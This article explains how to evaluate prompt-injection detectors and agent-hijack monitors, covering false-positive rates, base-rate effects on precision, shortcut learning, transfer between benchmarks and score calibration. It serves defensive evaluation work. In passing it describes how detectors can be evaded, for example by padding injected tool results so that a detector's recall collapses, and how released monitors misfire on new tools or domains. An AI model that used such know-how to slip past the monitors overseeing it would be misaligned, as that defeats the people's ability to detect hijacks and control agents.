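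They first ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, then picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini removed irrelevant candidates, and three people with security expertise scored the rest. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences around the remaining words, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words. After another automated check, people reviewed every sentence by hand.

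Li and Liu report the share of prompts that each detector correctly passed. Subtracting it from 100 percent gives the false-positive rate. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since newer versions have replaced several of the detectors:

| Detector (2024) | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks caught on other data sets |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
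| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

PromptGuard flagged nearly everything that contained a trigger word, whether or not it was an attack. NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that never flags anything gets a perfect score. This means 50 percent is not a useful baseline, although Li and Liu describe ProtectAI v2's result as close to random guessing. LlamaGuard3 flags almost nothing, so a NotInject result needs a recall figure beside it.

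Newer models wrongly flag far fewer of the same prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several safety classifiers. Granite, the most affected, flagged 2 of the 113 prompts with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three. Qwen3Guard's count rose from 0 to 4, and LLaDA-Guard, which the study introduces, flagged none. These classifiers are designed to detect unsafe content in general, so a low rate here does not show that they can recognise injections. The few false flags sometimes came with high confidence. WildGuard flagged only one of the prompts with two trigger words, but with 99.44 percent confidence.

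Small changes to a detector can bring false positives back. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) added a rule that recognises attacks reworded with synonyms, and false positives on NotInject rose from 3 to 13 of 339. The rule treated a harmless request to show the instructions for a chemistry demonstration much like an attempt to extract the model's hidden instructions.

A detector can also do well on NotInject because it was trained on similar text. To train InjecGuard, Li and Liu fed an early version every word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless texts containing combinations of those fragments, and Li and Liu retrained InjecGuard with them. Its false-positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7 to 12.7 percent. They did not train on NotInject itself, but GPT-4o-mini had written both sets of texts around short lists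 of suspicious words. *CAPTURE* (2025) went further and used NotInject's trigger words to generate harmless training examples for its own detectors.

The improvement did not carry over to agents. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports that InjecGuard and PIGuard returned identical scores on every input tested, and that PIGuard flagged 29.5 percent of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs. NotInject also has 339 examples, but the two sets are unrelated. PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to one of the flagged outputs, a message confirming a new password, which contains no instruction.

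### Is the defence wrong, or the policy?

Zhu and colleagues disputed nine of MELON's false positives because the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list at a web address. A defence that flags the list has found a real instruction from a third party. Whether the flag is a mistake depends on whether that web page is allowed to direct the agent, which can't be determined from the text alone.

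*What Guides the Agent?* (2026) describes a defence that makes the two decisions separately. It locates the passage guiding the agent's current action and identifies who supplied it. A policy that the operator can configure gives each supplier a level of authority, and the defence flags the action if that level is below the minimum the action requires. *SpanGuard* (2026) also separates locating an instruction from deciding whether it is authorised.

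Suppose an operator gives the user trust level 3 and all tools and web pages level 1. Rewording a sentence requires level 1, and making a payment requires level 3. The grammar checker's advice should pass under this policy. If the defence flags it, that is an error a better detector would fix. A to-do list on a web page should trigger a flag if it asks for a payment, even if the user wrote the list and wants the payment made. Further training would not remove this flag, because the defence applied the policy correctly. To avoid this flag, the operator would have to trust that page more or let the agent ask the user for approval.

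Testers can tell these cases apart only if they write down the policy before labelling the data. They should count flags that break the policy separately from flags that follow it but obstruct a legitimate task. Only the first group reflects the detector's quality, but both count as harm to the user, who loses the task either way.

### From one item to a whole run

If false flags are independent, a false-positive rate of 1 percent per item means that 18 percent of 20-item runs contain at least one false flag, by the earlier formula 1 − (1 − q)^n. If they aren't independent, the share of runs affected can be anywhere from 1 to 20 percent. It is 1 percent when the false flags are concentrated in runs where all 20 items are flagged, and 20 percent when no run has more than one. The average number of false flags is 0.2 per run in both cases.

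*Passing the Test You Trained On* counted both outputs and tasks, so its results show how far the formula can miss. AgentDojo's 97 tasks had 3.5 outputs each on average:

| Detector | Outputs flagged | Tasks with a flag, by the formula | Tasks with a flag, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |

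Prompt Guard 1 flagged the most outputs but affected the fewest tasks, so its false flags must have been more concentrated.

The formula would give a somewhat high estimate even if the flags were independent, because tasks differ in length. If half the tasks had one output and half had six, the average would still be 3.5. With a 30 percent chance of a flag on each output, 30 percent of the short tasks and 88 percent of the long ones would have at least one flag, an average of 59 percent. Putting the average length into the formula gives 71 percent.

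Assuming that false positives are independent also obscures which users they affect. A classifier that always returns the same score for the same text will flag PIGuard's password message every time, so a user who changes passwords through the agent faces a 100 percent false-positive rate on that task and can't get around it by retrying.

Testers who have labelled only single items may have to rely on the formula. Liu and colleagues collected 806 harmless comments and issue reports from 120 web pages. Their combined detector, which flags a text if any of five text detectors does, flagged 2.48 percent of them. With an average of 6.7 texts per page, the formula gives 15.5 percent as the share of pages with at least one flagged text. The actual share can't exceed 16.7 percent, because 2.48 percent of 806 is 20 texts, which can lie on at most 20 of the 120 pages. It could be much lower if a few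 pages contained most of the flagged texts.

Adding detectors raises the false-positive rate, much as adding items does. Across all 2,707 benign texts, the combined detector's false-positive rate was 1.70 percent, almost exactly the sum of the five separate rates, so the detectors must have wrongly flagged mostly different texts. Requiring a majority of the five to agree removed the false alarms, but recall fell from 31 to 6 percent.

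### Logging and blocking

If a defence only logs its flags, a false flag wastes a reviewer's time. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent per item, 1,000 benign runs of 20 items each will produce about 200 false flags, however they cluster. At three minutes each, they take ten hours to review. If a reviewer can dismiss all the flags in a run together, clustering can make the review much shorter, because the 200 flags might come from only ten runs.

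When a defence blocks what it flags, a single false flag can end the task, so the false positive rate should be reported per run. *Passing the Test You Trained On* counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's outputs. By this measure, ProtectAI v2 would block 69.1 percent of harmless AgentDojo tasks, Wolf Defender 3.1 percent and Horizon-Labs none.

These figures are estimates, because no agent was running when the detectors judged the outputs. The count could be too high, since some defences drop the flagged output and let the agent continue, and an agent might well finish its task without seeing a confirmation message. But a real agent also makes unnecessary calls and retries, and false flags on their outputs would push the count up.

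A block can also do harm beyond the loss of the task. The password message comes from a task in which the user wanted to change a password and pay a bill. Stopping the agent there could leave the password changed and the bill unpaid. Reports should therefore include the step at which each block occurred and whether the agent had already changed anything.

### Removing a passage

Some defences delete the suspicious passage and pass the rest to the agent. SpanGuard describes one, DataFilter, which removes malicious instructions from untrusted data before the agent's model reads it. A false flag then deletes harmless text, and the loss is easy to overlook. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a research note by Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, points out that a translation with one sentence missing can still read fluently.

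The same researchers, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, measured such losses in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their benchmark, SecFid, gives a model a task on a document that contains an inserted question, or probe. In one example, the task is to list the universities that the document mentions, and the probe is a question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the probe answers "California", one that treats it as part of the document adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. If the probe were only an instruction to say a certain word, the last two outcomes would be indistinguishable, because the list would be the same in both.

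SecFid has 1,168 such cases in translation, editing, extraction and counting. Security is the share of cases in which the model does not obey the probe. Fidelity is the share in which it does not ignore it. A third rate, processed, is the share in which the output treats the probe as content. Hermon and colleagues tested 48 combinations of models, defences and reasoning settings, including these:

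| Model and defence | Security | Fidelity | Processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 50.9% | 92.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 47.8% | 96.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% | 70.1% |

SecAlign and DefensiveTokens give the smaller model almost the same security, but it ignores the probe about twice as often with DefensiveTokens. No combination scored high on both security and fidelity. Models without an added defence also lose content. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 85.2 percent on security and 67.7 percent on fidelity.

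The fidelity column overstates how well the undefended models perform, because fidelity falls only when a model ignores the probe, not when the probe hijacks the output. On the smaller Llama model, SecAlign lowers fidelity by 18 points but raises the processed rate by 17, because many outputs that would have been hijacked are now correct. Readers who want to know how much of the content survives therefore need the processed rate as well.

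Most of these defences are trained models that raise no flags, so they have no false-positive rate. SecAlign, for example, fine-tunes the model to prefer the user's instruction over the injected one. Figures for such defences do not predict how much a flagging defence would delete, but the same measure could be used for both. A tester could run SecFid's probes through a defence that removes passages and count how often it deletes content that the task needs. Every SecFid case contains a probe, so this test would cover text that looks like an instruction but provide little evidence about losses in ordinary prose.

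The loss also depends on how the model was trained. Hermon and colleagues trained the smaller SecAlign model further, rewarding it for processing probes rather than ignoring them. On editing tasks left out of this training, the model then ignored 16.8 percent of probes, down from 53.5 percent, and still obeyed fewer than 1 percent.

Hermon and colleagues also adapted 252 scenarios in which an agent reads the probe in a tool's output. Adding SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B raised security from 72.2 to 98.0 percent but lowered fidelity from 44.0 to 31.7 percent, which they see as the same trade-off. The trade-off is less clear across models, since GPT-5.4 reached 100 percent security and 67.1 percent fidelity, better on both than either Llama model with or without SecAlign.

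Whether to remove a doubtful passage depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the passage is an attack, H the harm from a hijack and L the harm from losing a harmless passage. Keeping the passage does pH harm on average and removing it does (1 − p)L, so removal does less harm when p is greater than L/(L + H). This threshold is 0.01 for a payments agent where a hijack does 99 times as much harm as a lost passage, and 0.8 for a translation service where a lost sentence does four times as much harm as a hijack. If a sentence has a 50 percent chance of being an attack, the payments agent's defence should therefore remove it and the translation service's should keep it.

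## Would the result hold where attacks are rare and inputs are new?

In the invented test of 500 runs, one run in five contains an attack, and 80 percent of the defence's flags are correct. An assistant that reads a company's ordinary email might encounter an injection in only one run in a hundred, or far less often. Suppose the same defence monitors 10,000 runs, 100 of them attacked. It flags 80 of the attacked runs, given its recall of 0.80, and 495 of the 9,900 benign ones, given its false-positive rate of 0.05. Precision falls to 80/575 = 0.14, so about six flags in seven are false, even though the defence's recall and false-positive rate have not changed.

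Bayes' rule gives the general formula. It turns the probability of a flag given an attack into the probability of an attack given a flag. With attack rate π, recall R and false-positive rate F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The numerator is the share of all runs that contain an attack and get a flag, and the denominator is the share that get a flag for any reason. Dividing correct flags by false ones gives a simpler form:

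correct flags / false flags = (R/F) × π/(1 − π).

In the example, R/F is 0.80/0.05 = 16. The test has one attacked run for every four benign ones, so there are 16 × 1/4 = 4 correct flags for each false one. At a 1 percent attack rate, there are only 16 × 1/99 = 0.16 correct flags for each false one. Half the flags are correct at an attack rate of 5.9 percent, where there are 16 benign runs for each attacked one.

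When attacks are rare, precision therefore depends on the ratio R/F, which can rank defences very differently from recall. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gave the same judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, four different prompts and measured how well it detected indirect injections. The precision columns below follow from the published rates:

| Prompt for the judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision, half attacks | Precision, 1% attacks |
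|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 11.0% | 1.4% | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Mentions indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| "Security analyst" role | 93.0% | 18.9% | 0.83 | 0.05 |

On a balanced test, each of the four prompts appears to give mostly correct flags. At a 1 percent attack rate, the prompt with the highest recall has the lowest precision. The prompt with the highest precision misses three-quarters of the injections, so precision alone isn't enough to choose a prompt either.

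### The base-rate fallacy

The argument is older than AI agents. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied it to software that watches computer systems for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging how likely something is without considering how common it is. The paper's first example is a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

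Axelsson then imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that rate, a detector that caught only 70 percent would still have 58 percent real alarms. He concluded that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limit what such a system can do.

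The invented defence behaves the same way. At a 1 percent attack rate, raising its recall from 0.80 to 1 would increase precision only from 0.14 to 0.17. Cutting its false-positive rate from 5 to 0.5 percent instead would increase precision to 0.62.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (journal version, 2000), also considers how people respond to false alarms. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. Erbacher, in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), re-examined the base-rate argument and found that security researchers still did not clearly understand how low a false-alarm rate must be.

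Axelsson's attack rate is per log record, so it can't be compared directly with a rate per agent run. If each run has 20 outputs and one run in 100 contains a single injected output, the attack rate is 1 percent per run but 0.05 percent per output. The attack rate, recall and false-positive rate in the formula must all use the same unit.

When attacks are rare, the absence of a flag also looks more informative than it is. In the 10,000 runs above, the defence leaves 9,425 unflagged, and only 20 of them (0.2 percent) contain an attack. But even if the defence had flagged nothing, only 1 percent of the unflagged runs would have contained one.

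### When nobody knows the attack rate

Axelsson described his own base rates as subjective and called for measurements. Such measurements for agents are at an early stage. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, study how common injections are on web pages. A Google report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* describes repeated searches of a large public web archive for known attacks. Malicious injections there rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, so the attack rate changes over time. The share of web pages with an injection doesn't give the attack rate for a particular agent, which depends on the pages it opens and on whether anyone is targeting its user.

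An operator might hope to work out the attack rate from the number of flags. The defence flags a share πR + (1 − π)F of all runs, and solving for π gives

π = (share flagged − F)/(R − F).

Estimating the attack rate this way works poorly when attacks are rare. Suppose the attack rate is 1 percent and the defence's false-positive rate in use is 6 percent, but the operator assumes the 5 percent measured in the test. The defence flags 6.74 percent of runs, and the formula gives an attack rate of 2.3 percent, more than twice the true rate.

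A single precision figure is therefore a poor summary. A report can instead plot precision as a curve against the attack rate, from the rate in the test down to the lowest that seems plausible. For the invented defence, some points on the curve are:

| Attack rate | Precision | False flags per correct flag | Flags per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the test) | 0.80 | 0.25 | 200 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.56 | 125 |
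| 5% | 0.46 | 1.2 | 88 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 65 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 6.2 | 58 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 62 | 51 |

The last column shows that the reviewer's work hardly shrinks as the attack rate falls below 2 percent, because nearly all of the flags are already false. If the attack rate is between 0.1 and 2 percent, precision is between 0.02 and 0.25. Readers can also draw the curve themselves if the report gives recall and the false-positive rate at a stated threshold. The meaning of a confidence score also changes with the attack rate.

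All of these calculations assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same outside the test and only the share of attacks changes.

### Agent detectors at a 2 percent attack rate

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations, all from 2025 or 2026, of detectors that look for hijacks or anomalies in records of agents' actions. In test sets that also included normal samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the samples. None varied that share, and only four evaluations reported a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold, such as AUROC. The audit relied on targeted searches, so it may have missed other evaluations.

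Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, the collection of synthetic agent runs. They trained several simple detectors:

- a "behaviour" detector, a logistic regression on ten features such as the number of steps and the average length of tool results;
- a "behaviour and tools" detector, which also counts how often the agent called each tool;
- a "sequence" detector, a small recurrent neural network that reads the tool names in order, together with the ten features;
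- a "words" detector, a logistic regression on the words in the full text of the run.

They set each threshold so that the detector flagged 80 percent of the attacks in the training data. They also ran the action monitor AlignmentCheck with its released decision rule. The precision column assumes that 2 percent of runs contain a successful attack:

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
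|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 |
| Behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 |
| Words | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.000 | at least 0.771 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 |

Only the words detector would produce mostly correct flags. It raised no false alarms on 825 negatives, but that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 0.4 percent, so the table gives a lower bound for its precision. There is also an unfavourable explanation for its success, discussed below.

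Precision varied almost as much with the choice of negatives. The behaviour-and-tools detector flagged 11.8 percent of ordinary benign runs but 38.7 percent of hard negatives, the benign runs that resemble attacks. The false-positive rate in the table averages over both kinds, with hard negatives making up 27 percent of the pool. At the same 2 percent attack rate, precision would be 0.117 with only ordinary benign runs and 0.039 with only hard negatives. An operator therefore needs to know both the attack rate and the share of the agent's benign runs that resemble attacks.

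The best-performing detector in *PIDS-Bench* shows an even larger effect. It had an F1 score of 0.988 on the standard test, where it flagged 1.2 percent of benign prompts. It flagged 31 percent of a second set of benign prompts, taken from public collections, that mention security or instructions. If attacks made up 1 percent of inputs, its precision could not exceed 0.45 with the standard test's benign prompts or 0.03 with the second set, even if it caught every attack.

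Abbasi and colleagues summarise performance over all thresholds with average precision, calculated for a stated attack rate. They multiply each increase in recall by the precision at that threshold and add the products. In the invented test, recall rises by 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 at the first, second and third thresholds. At the test's own attack rate, average precision is 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.73. At a 1 percent attack rate, the three precisions fall to 0.27, 0.14 and 0.01 and average precision falls to 0.17, while AUROC stays at 0.88. The behaviour-and-tools detector's average precision is 0.52 at a 10 percent attack rate, 0.23 at 2 percent and 0.16 at 1 percent.

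### Tools that were not in the training data

Agents gain new tools all the time. To measure the effect on detectors, Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test whose tool appeared in training. They lowered it on AgentDrift by masking a random selection of the 103 tool names at test time, leaving everything else in the runs unchanged:

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
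|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.045 | 0.737 |

The best and worst detectors swapped places at a coverage of roughly 50 percent, so a team that picked the sequence detector on its test results could end up with the weaker detector once about half of its tools were new.

The reversal comes mainly from inputs the detectors were not trained on. The sequence detector represents every unknown tool by one special symbol. That symbol never occurred in the training runs, so its effect on the score was arbitrary, and it pushed benign runs towards the attack side. When Abbasi and colleagues randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names with the symbol during training, the false-positive rate stayed between 5 and 7 percent at every level of coverage, but AUROC still fell from 0.943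 to 0.794.

Masked names are artificial, so Abbasi and colleagues also held out each of AgentDrift's five domains, such as banking or coding, with all its tools. In all five, the behaviour detector ranked above the behaviour-and-tools detector, which ranked above the sequence detector. A similar test on recorded AgentDojo runs did not consistently place the behaviour detector above the behaviour-and-tools detector, so the reversal may be less common where tool sets overlap.

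Thresholds set in training failed in new domains even for detectors that still ranked most attacks above benign cases. One detector converts the text of each step into an embedding, so a new tool name can still resemble those seen in training. Its AUROC stayed above 0.90 in every held-out domain. But at the training threshold, its recall fell from 0.80 to 0.35 in banking, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.1 to 10.6 percent in web tasks. At a 2 percent attack rate, that false-positive rate would limit precision to 0.16 even with perfect recall.

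New subject matter can cause a detector to miss attacks or to flag benign text. *PIDS-Bench* tested a detector based on DistilBERT, a small language model, on text from specialised fields. The detector caught only 44 percent of attacks phrased in programming vocabulary, though it rarely flagged benign code. On legal text it caught 99 percent of attacks but flagged about a quarter of the benign passages, a share that varied widely between training runs.

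### Shortcut learning

A detector that fails on new inputs may never have learned to recognise attacks. It may instead have relied on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but has no necessary connection to it, a problem called shortcut learning. For example, if every malicious example in a collection comes from a hacking contest and every benign one from office email, a detector can score well by recognising office email.

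The words detector's near-perfect result on AgentDrift seems to come from a shortcut in the data. The token "2026" appears in 74 percent of the benign training runs but in under 5 percent of the attacked ones, because the generating software used a different template for each category. Removing all digits hardly changed the result, since many other words carried the same information. AgentDojo has a different shortcut, which is that five fixed phrases used to introduce the injections appear in 99.6 percent of the hijacked runs and in no benign run. A rule that searches for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998, but it also flags 94.7 percent of the attacks that failed.

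Attackers can control some shortcuts. On AgentDrift, the behaviour detector relied heavily on the length of tool results, which happened to be shorter in attacked runs. Adding 1,200 characters to each injected result cut the recall of the behaviour-and-tools detector from 0.771 to 0.033. Abbasi and colleagues did not check whether the padded injections would still have hijacked an agent. On AgentDojo, tool results are slightly longer in attacked runs, the reverse of AgentDrift.

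Detectors can also learn shortcuts from the way testers split their data. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 agent tasks. With a random split, runs of the same task appeared in both training and test data. A detector that read only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments then had an AUROC of 0.898. When no task appeared in both sets, its AUROC was 0.640. Different tasks use different tools, so the detector had apparently learned which tasks went with attacks. The AUROC of a detector that also read the content fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891. Even the scores from the stricter split may be too high, because the benign runs came from eight language models and the attacked runs targeted only one.

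The same precaution made little difference on AgentDrift, where all tasks in a domain share one set of tools. Detectors also don't always use an available shortcut. Nearly all of AgentDrift's test runs share their fictional user and company with a training run, which is why Pinjari and Saint-Germain's lookup worked. Yet Abbasi and colleagues found no clear drop in their detectors' AUROC when they kept the users and companies in the training runs separate from those in the test runs.

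### Leaving out a whole dataset

Separating tasks or users removes only the shortcuts that testers have thought of. Leave-one-dataset-out testing is broader. With 18 datasets, testers train a detector on 17, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each dataset has been left out once. A cue that works only within one dataset no longer helps, because the detector was not trained on any data from the dataset used to test it.

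Fomin compared this method with ordinary cross-validation, which splits the pooled data at random so that every dataset contributes to both training and testing. The 18 datasets held about 105,000 texts, and 47 percent were malicious, including injections, jailbreaks and harmful requests. The detectors were linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. For the probe on Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation but 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

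The drop varied greatly between datasets. Fomin tested the Llama probe on new samples from datasets used in training, and on the same datasets after leaving them out entirely:

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy, dataset used in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Attacks and benign prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
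| Enron | Benign business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and benign prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Enron contains no attacks, so every error there is a false positive. The false positive rate rises from 0.8 to 17.4 percent. If recall were 0.80 and 1 percent of inputs were attacks, this rise would reduce precision from 0.50 to 0.04. The two rates come from different samples, so the comparison is approximate, but sampling is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

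A classifier trained to identify which dataset a text came from was right 96.6 percent of the time. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only benign texts, so recognising one of them was enough to classify its texts correctly. Fomin also looked for shortcuts among the 50 features with the most influence on a classifier's decision. A feature counted as a shortcut if it lost at least half its weight when one of the datasets was left out of training. By this measure, 28 percent of the features were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B and 44 percent on Gemma 3 27B. On Llama, a stricter cut-off gave 14 percent and a looser one gave 56 percent.

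Fomin does not claim that these features caused the drop. Removing the 14 shortcuts found on Llama changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

Leave-one-dataset-out results depend on which datasets are in the collection. If several were built in the same way, leaving one out still leaves its shortcuts in the training data, and the result will be too optimistic. If the datasets are nothing like an operator's traffic, the result could be too high or too low. The method also uses fixed attacks, so it overstates recall against attackers who adapt to the defence.

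### From one agent benchmark to another

Abbasi and colleagues did a similar test with agent runs. They trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, where the detectors' AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. The behaviour-and-tools detector flagged 22.4 percent of the benign runs and 22.5 percent of the hijacked ones.

To check whether the detectors failed because the new benchmark was too difficult for them, Abbasi and colleagues trained the same five kinds of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on user tasks left out of training. The AUROCs were between 0.74 and 0.996, so most of the detectors could learn to recognise AgentDojo's hijacks but had learned something else from AgentDrift. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks, labels and how their runs were produced, and the experiment can't show which difference was responsible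 for the failure.

AlignmentCheck did transfer. Without training on either benchmark, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its input excludes tool results, so it can't rely on their wording or length, and it checks the agent against the user's goal, which is possible with any set of tools. However, Meta, which released the monitor, had evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind.

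The monitor again ranked runs well, but its flags were unreliable. With Llama, the monitor's own decision rule flagged 90.0 percent of hijacked runs and 17.3 percent of benign ones, so its precision would be 0.096 at a 2 percent attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3 and 3.8 percent, for a precision of 0.32, but the uncertainty is large (0.20 to 0.59) because there were only 392 benign runs. The same version had a precision of 0.054 on AgentDrift. An operator who had seen results from only one of the two benchmarks would badly misjudge how many flags to expect.

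Abbasi and colleagues end with seven recommendations for evaluating detectors of this kind:

1. Report AUROC together with average precision and precision at a fixed threshold, for stated attack rates such as 1 to 10 percent and with intervals.
2. State the mix of negatives behind every precision figure, and give the false-positive rate for each kind of negative and the recall for each attack pattern.
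3. Report tool coverage, and include a test in which many of the tools are new.
4. Fix thresholds without using test data, and report how they perform on each test set. If new tools may appear, mask some tool inputs during training.
5. Include a simple text-based detector to reveal surface cues, and vary the cues that an attacker controls.
6. Pair every test on a new benchmark with a control trained on that benchmark, and state how unsuccessful attacks count.
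7. Test released monitors in the same way, including their own decision rule at a stated attack rate.

Most testers could follow the first two with the scores they already have. The third and sixth may require new data or further training. The AgentDojo results suggest that operators also need a sample of their own benign runs to check a threshold before relying on it.

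## Does a confidence of 0.9 mean a 90 percent chance of attack?

An analyst who sees 0.9 beside a flag will probably take it as a 90 percent chance of an attack. That reading is correct only if the defence is calibrated, meaning that among the items it scores p, a share p are attacks. In symbols,

P(attack | score = p) = p, for every score p that the defence gives.

The defence in the invented test of 500 runs meets this condition exactly:

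| Score | Runs | Attacked runs | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 0.05 |

Calibrated scores also add up to the expected number of attacks. Here 50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.7 + 400 × 0.05 = 100, the number of attacked runs. Testers can use this total as a quick check, although individual scores can still be wrong when the total is right.

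Calibration, like a false-positive rate, applies to a particular unit, such as a step or a run. Suppose that each of a run's 20 steps independently has a 5 percent chance of containing an attack, and that a defence correctly scores every step 0.05. The chance that the run contains an attack is then 1 − 0.95^20 = 64 percent. For AlignmentCheck on one of their two models, Abbasi and colleagues used the highest step score as the run score. Under that rule, this run would still score 0.05.

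### Calibration and separation are different properties

A defence that gives every run in the test a score of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated, because 20 percent of those runs are attacks. But it can't distinguish attacked runs from benign ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. A second defence might give every attacked run 0.6 and every benign run 0.5. Its AUROC is 1, but its scores can't be read as probabilities, because every run scored 0.6 is an attack and no run scored 0.5 is.

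The second defence is much easier to repair, because a tester with labelled runs can replace 0.6 with 1 and 0.5 with 0. The first defence gives every run 0.2, so changing that number to another can't separate attacked runs from benign ones.

### What the number refers to

Many defences return a verdict and a confidence in that verdict. "Attack, 0.9" means an attack probability of 0.9, but "benign, 0.95" means an attack probability of 0.05. If a tester forgets to convert the benign verdicts to attack probabilities in the worked example, the 400 runs least likely to be attacks according to the defence get the highest score, and AUROC drops from 0.88 to 0.13. An AUROC far below 0.5 is often a sign of this mistake.

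A severity rating measures how much harm an attack would do if it were real. A defence might rate an attempt to read a calendar 0.2 and an attempt to empty a bank account 0.9, even if the evidence for the calendar attack is much stronger. Probability and severity both matter when deciding what to do, and the earlier rule for removing a doubtful passage used them as separate quantities, p and H. But a single score that blends them can't be calibrated, because no observed frequency corresponds to it.

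### Where the score comes from

A trained classifier computes a number z, called a logit, and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so z = 0 gives 0.5 and z = 2.2 gives 0.9. Training rewards high probabilities for the correct label, but the resulting probabilities often don't match the actual frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains why. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further just by becoming more confident. It then remains overconfident on new examples, where it makes more mistakes.

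A language model used as a judge has no separate output for the probability of an attack, so testers can take the probabilities it gives the two possible verdicts as its next token and rescale them to add up to 1. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.06 and "safe" 0.02, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the Liu and colleagues behind WAInjectBench) uses this method and reports that single words can change the score a lot. The guard model Llama-Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5 percent when the whole prompt was a space, and 18.2 percent when it was the word "unsafe".

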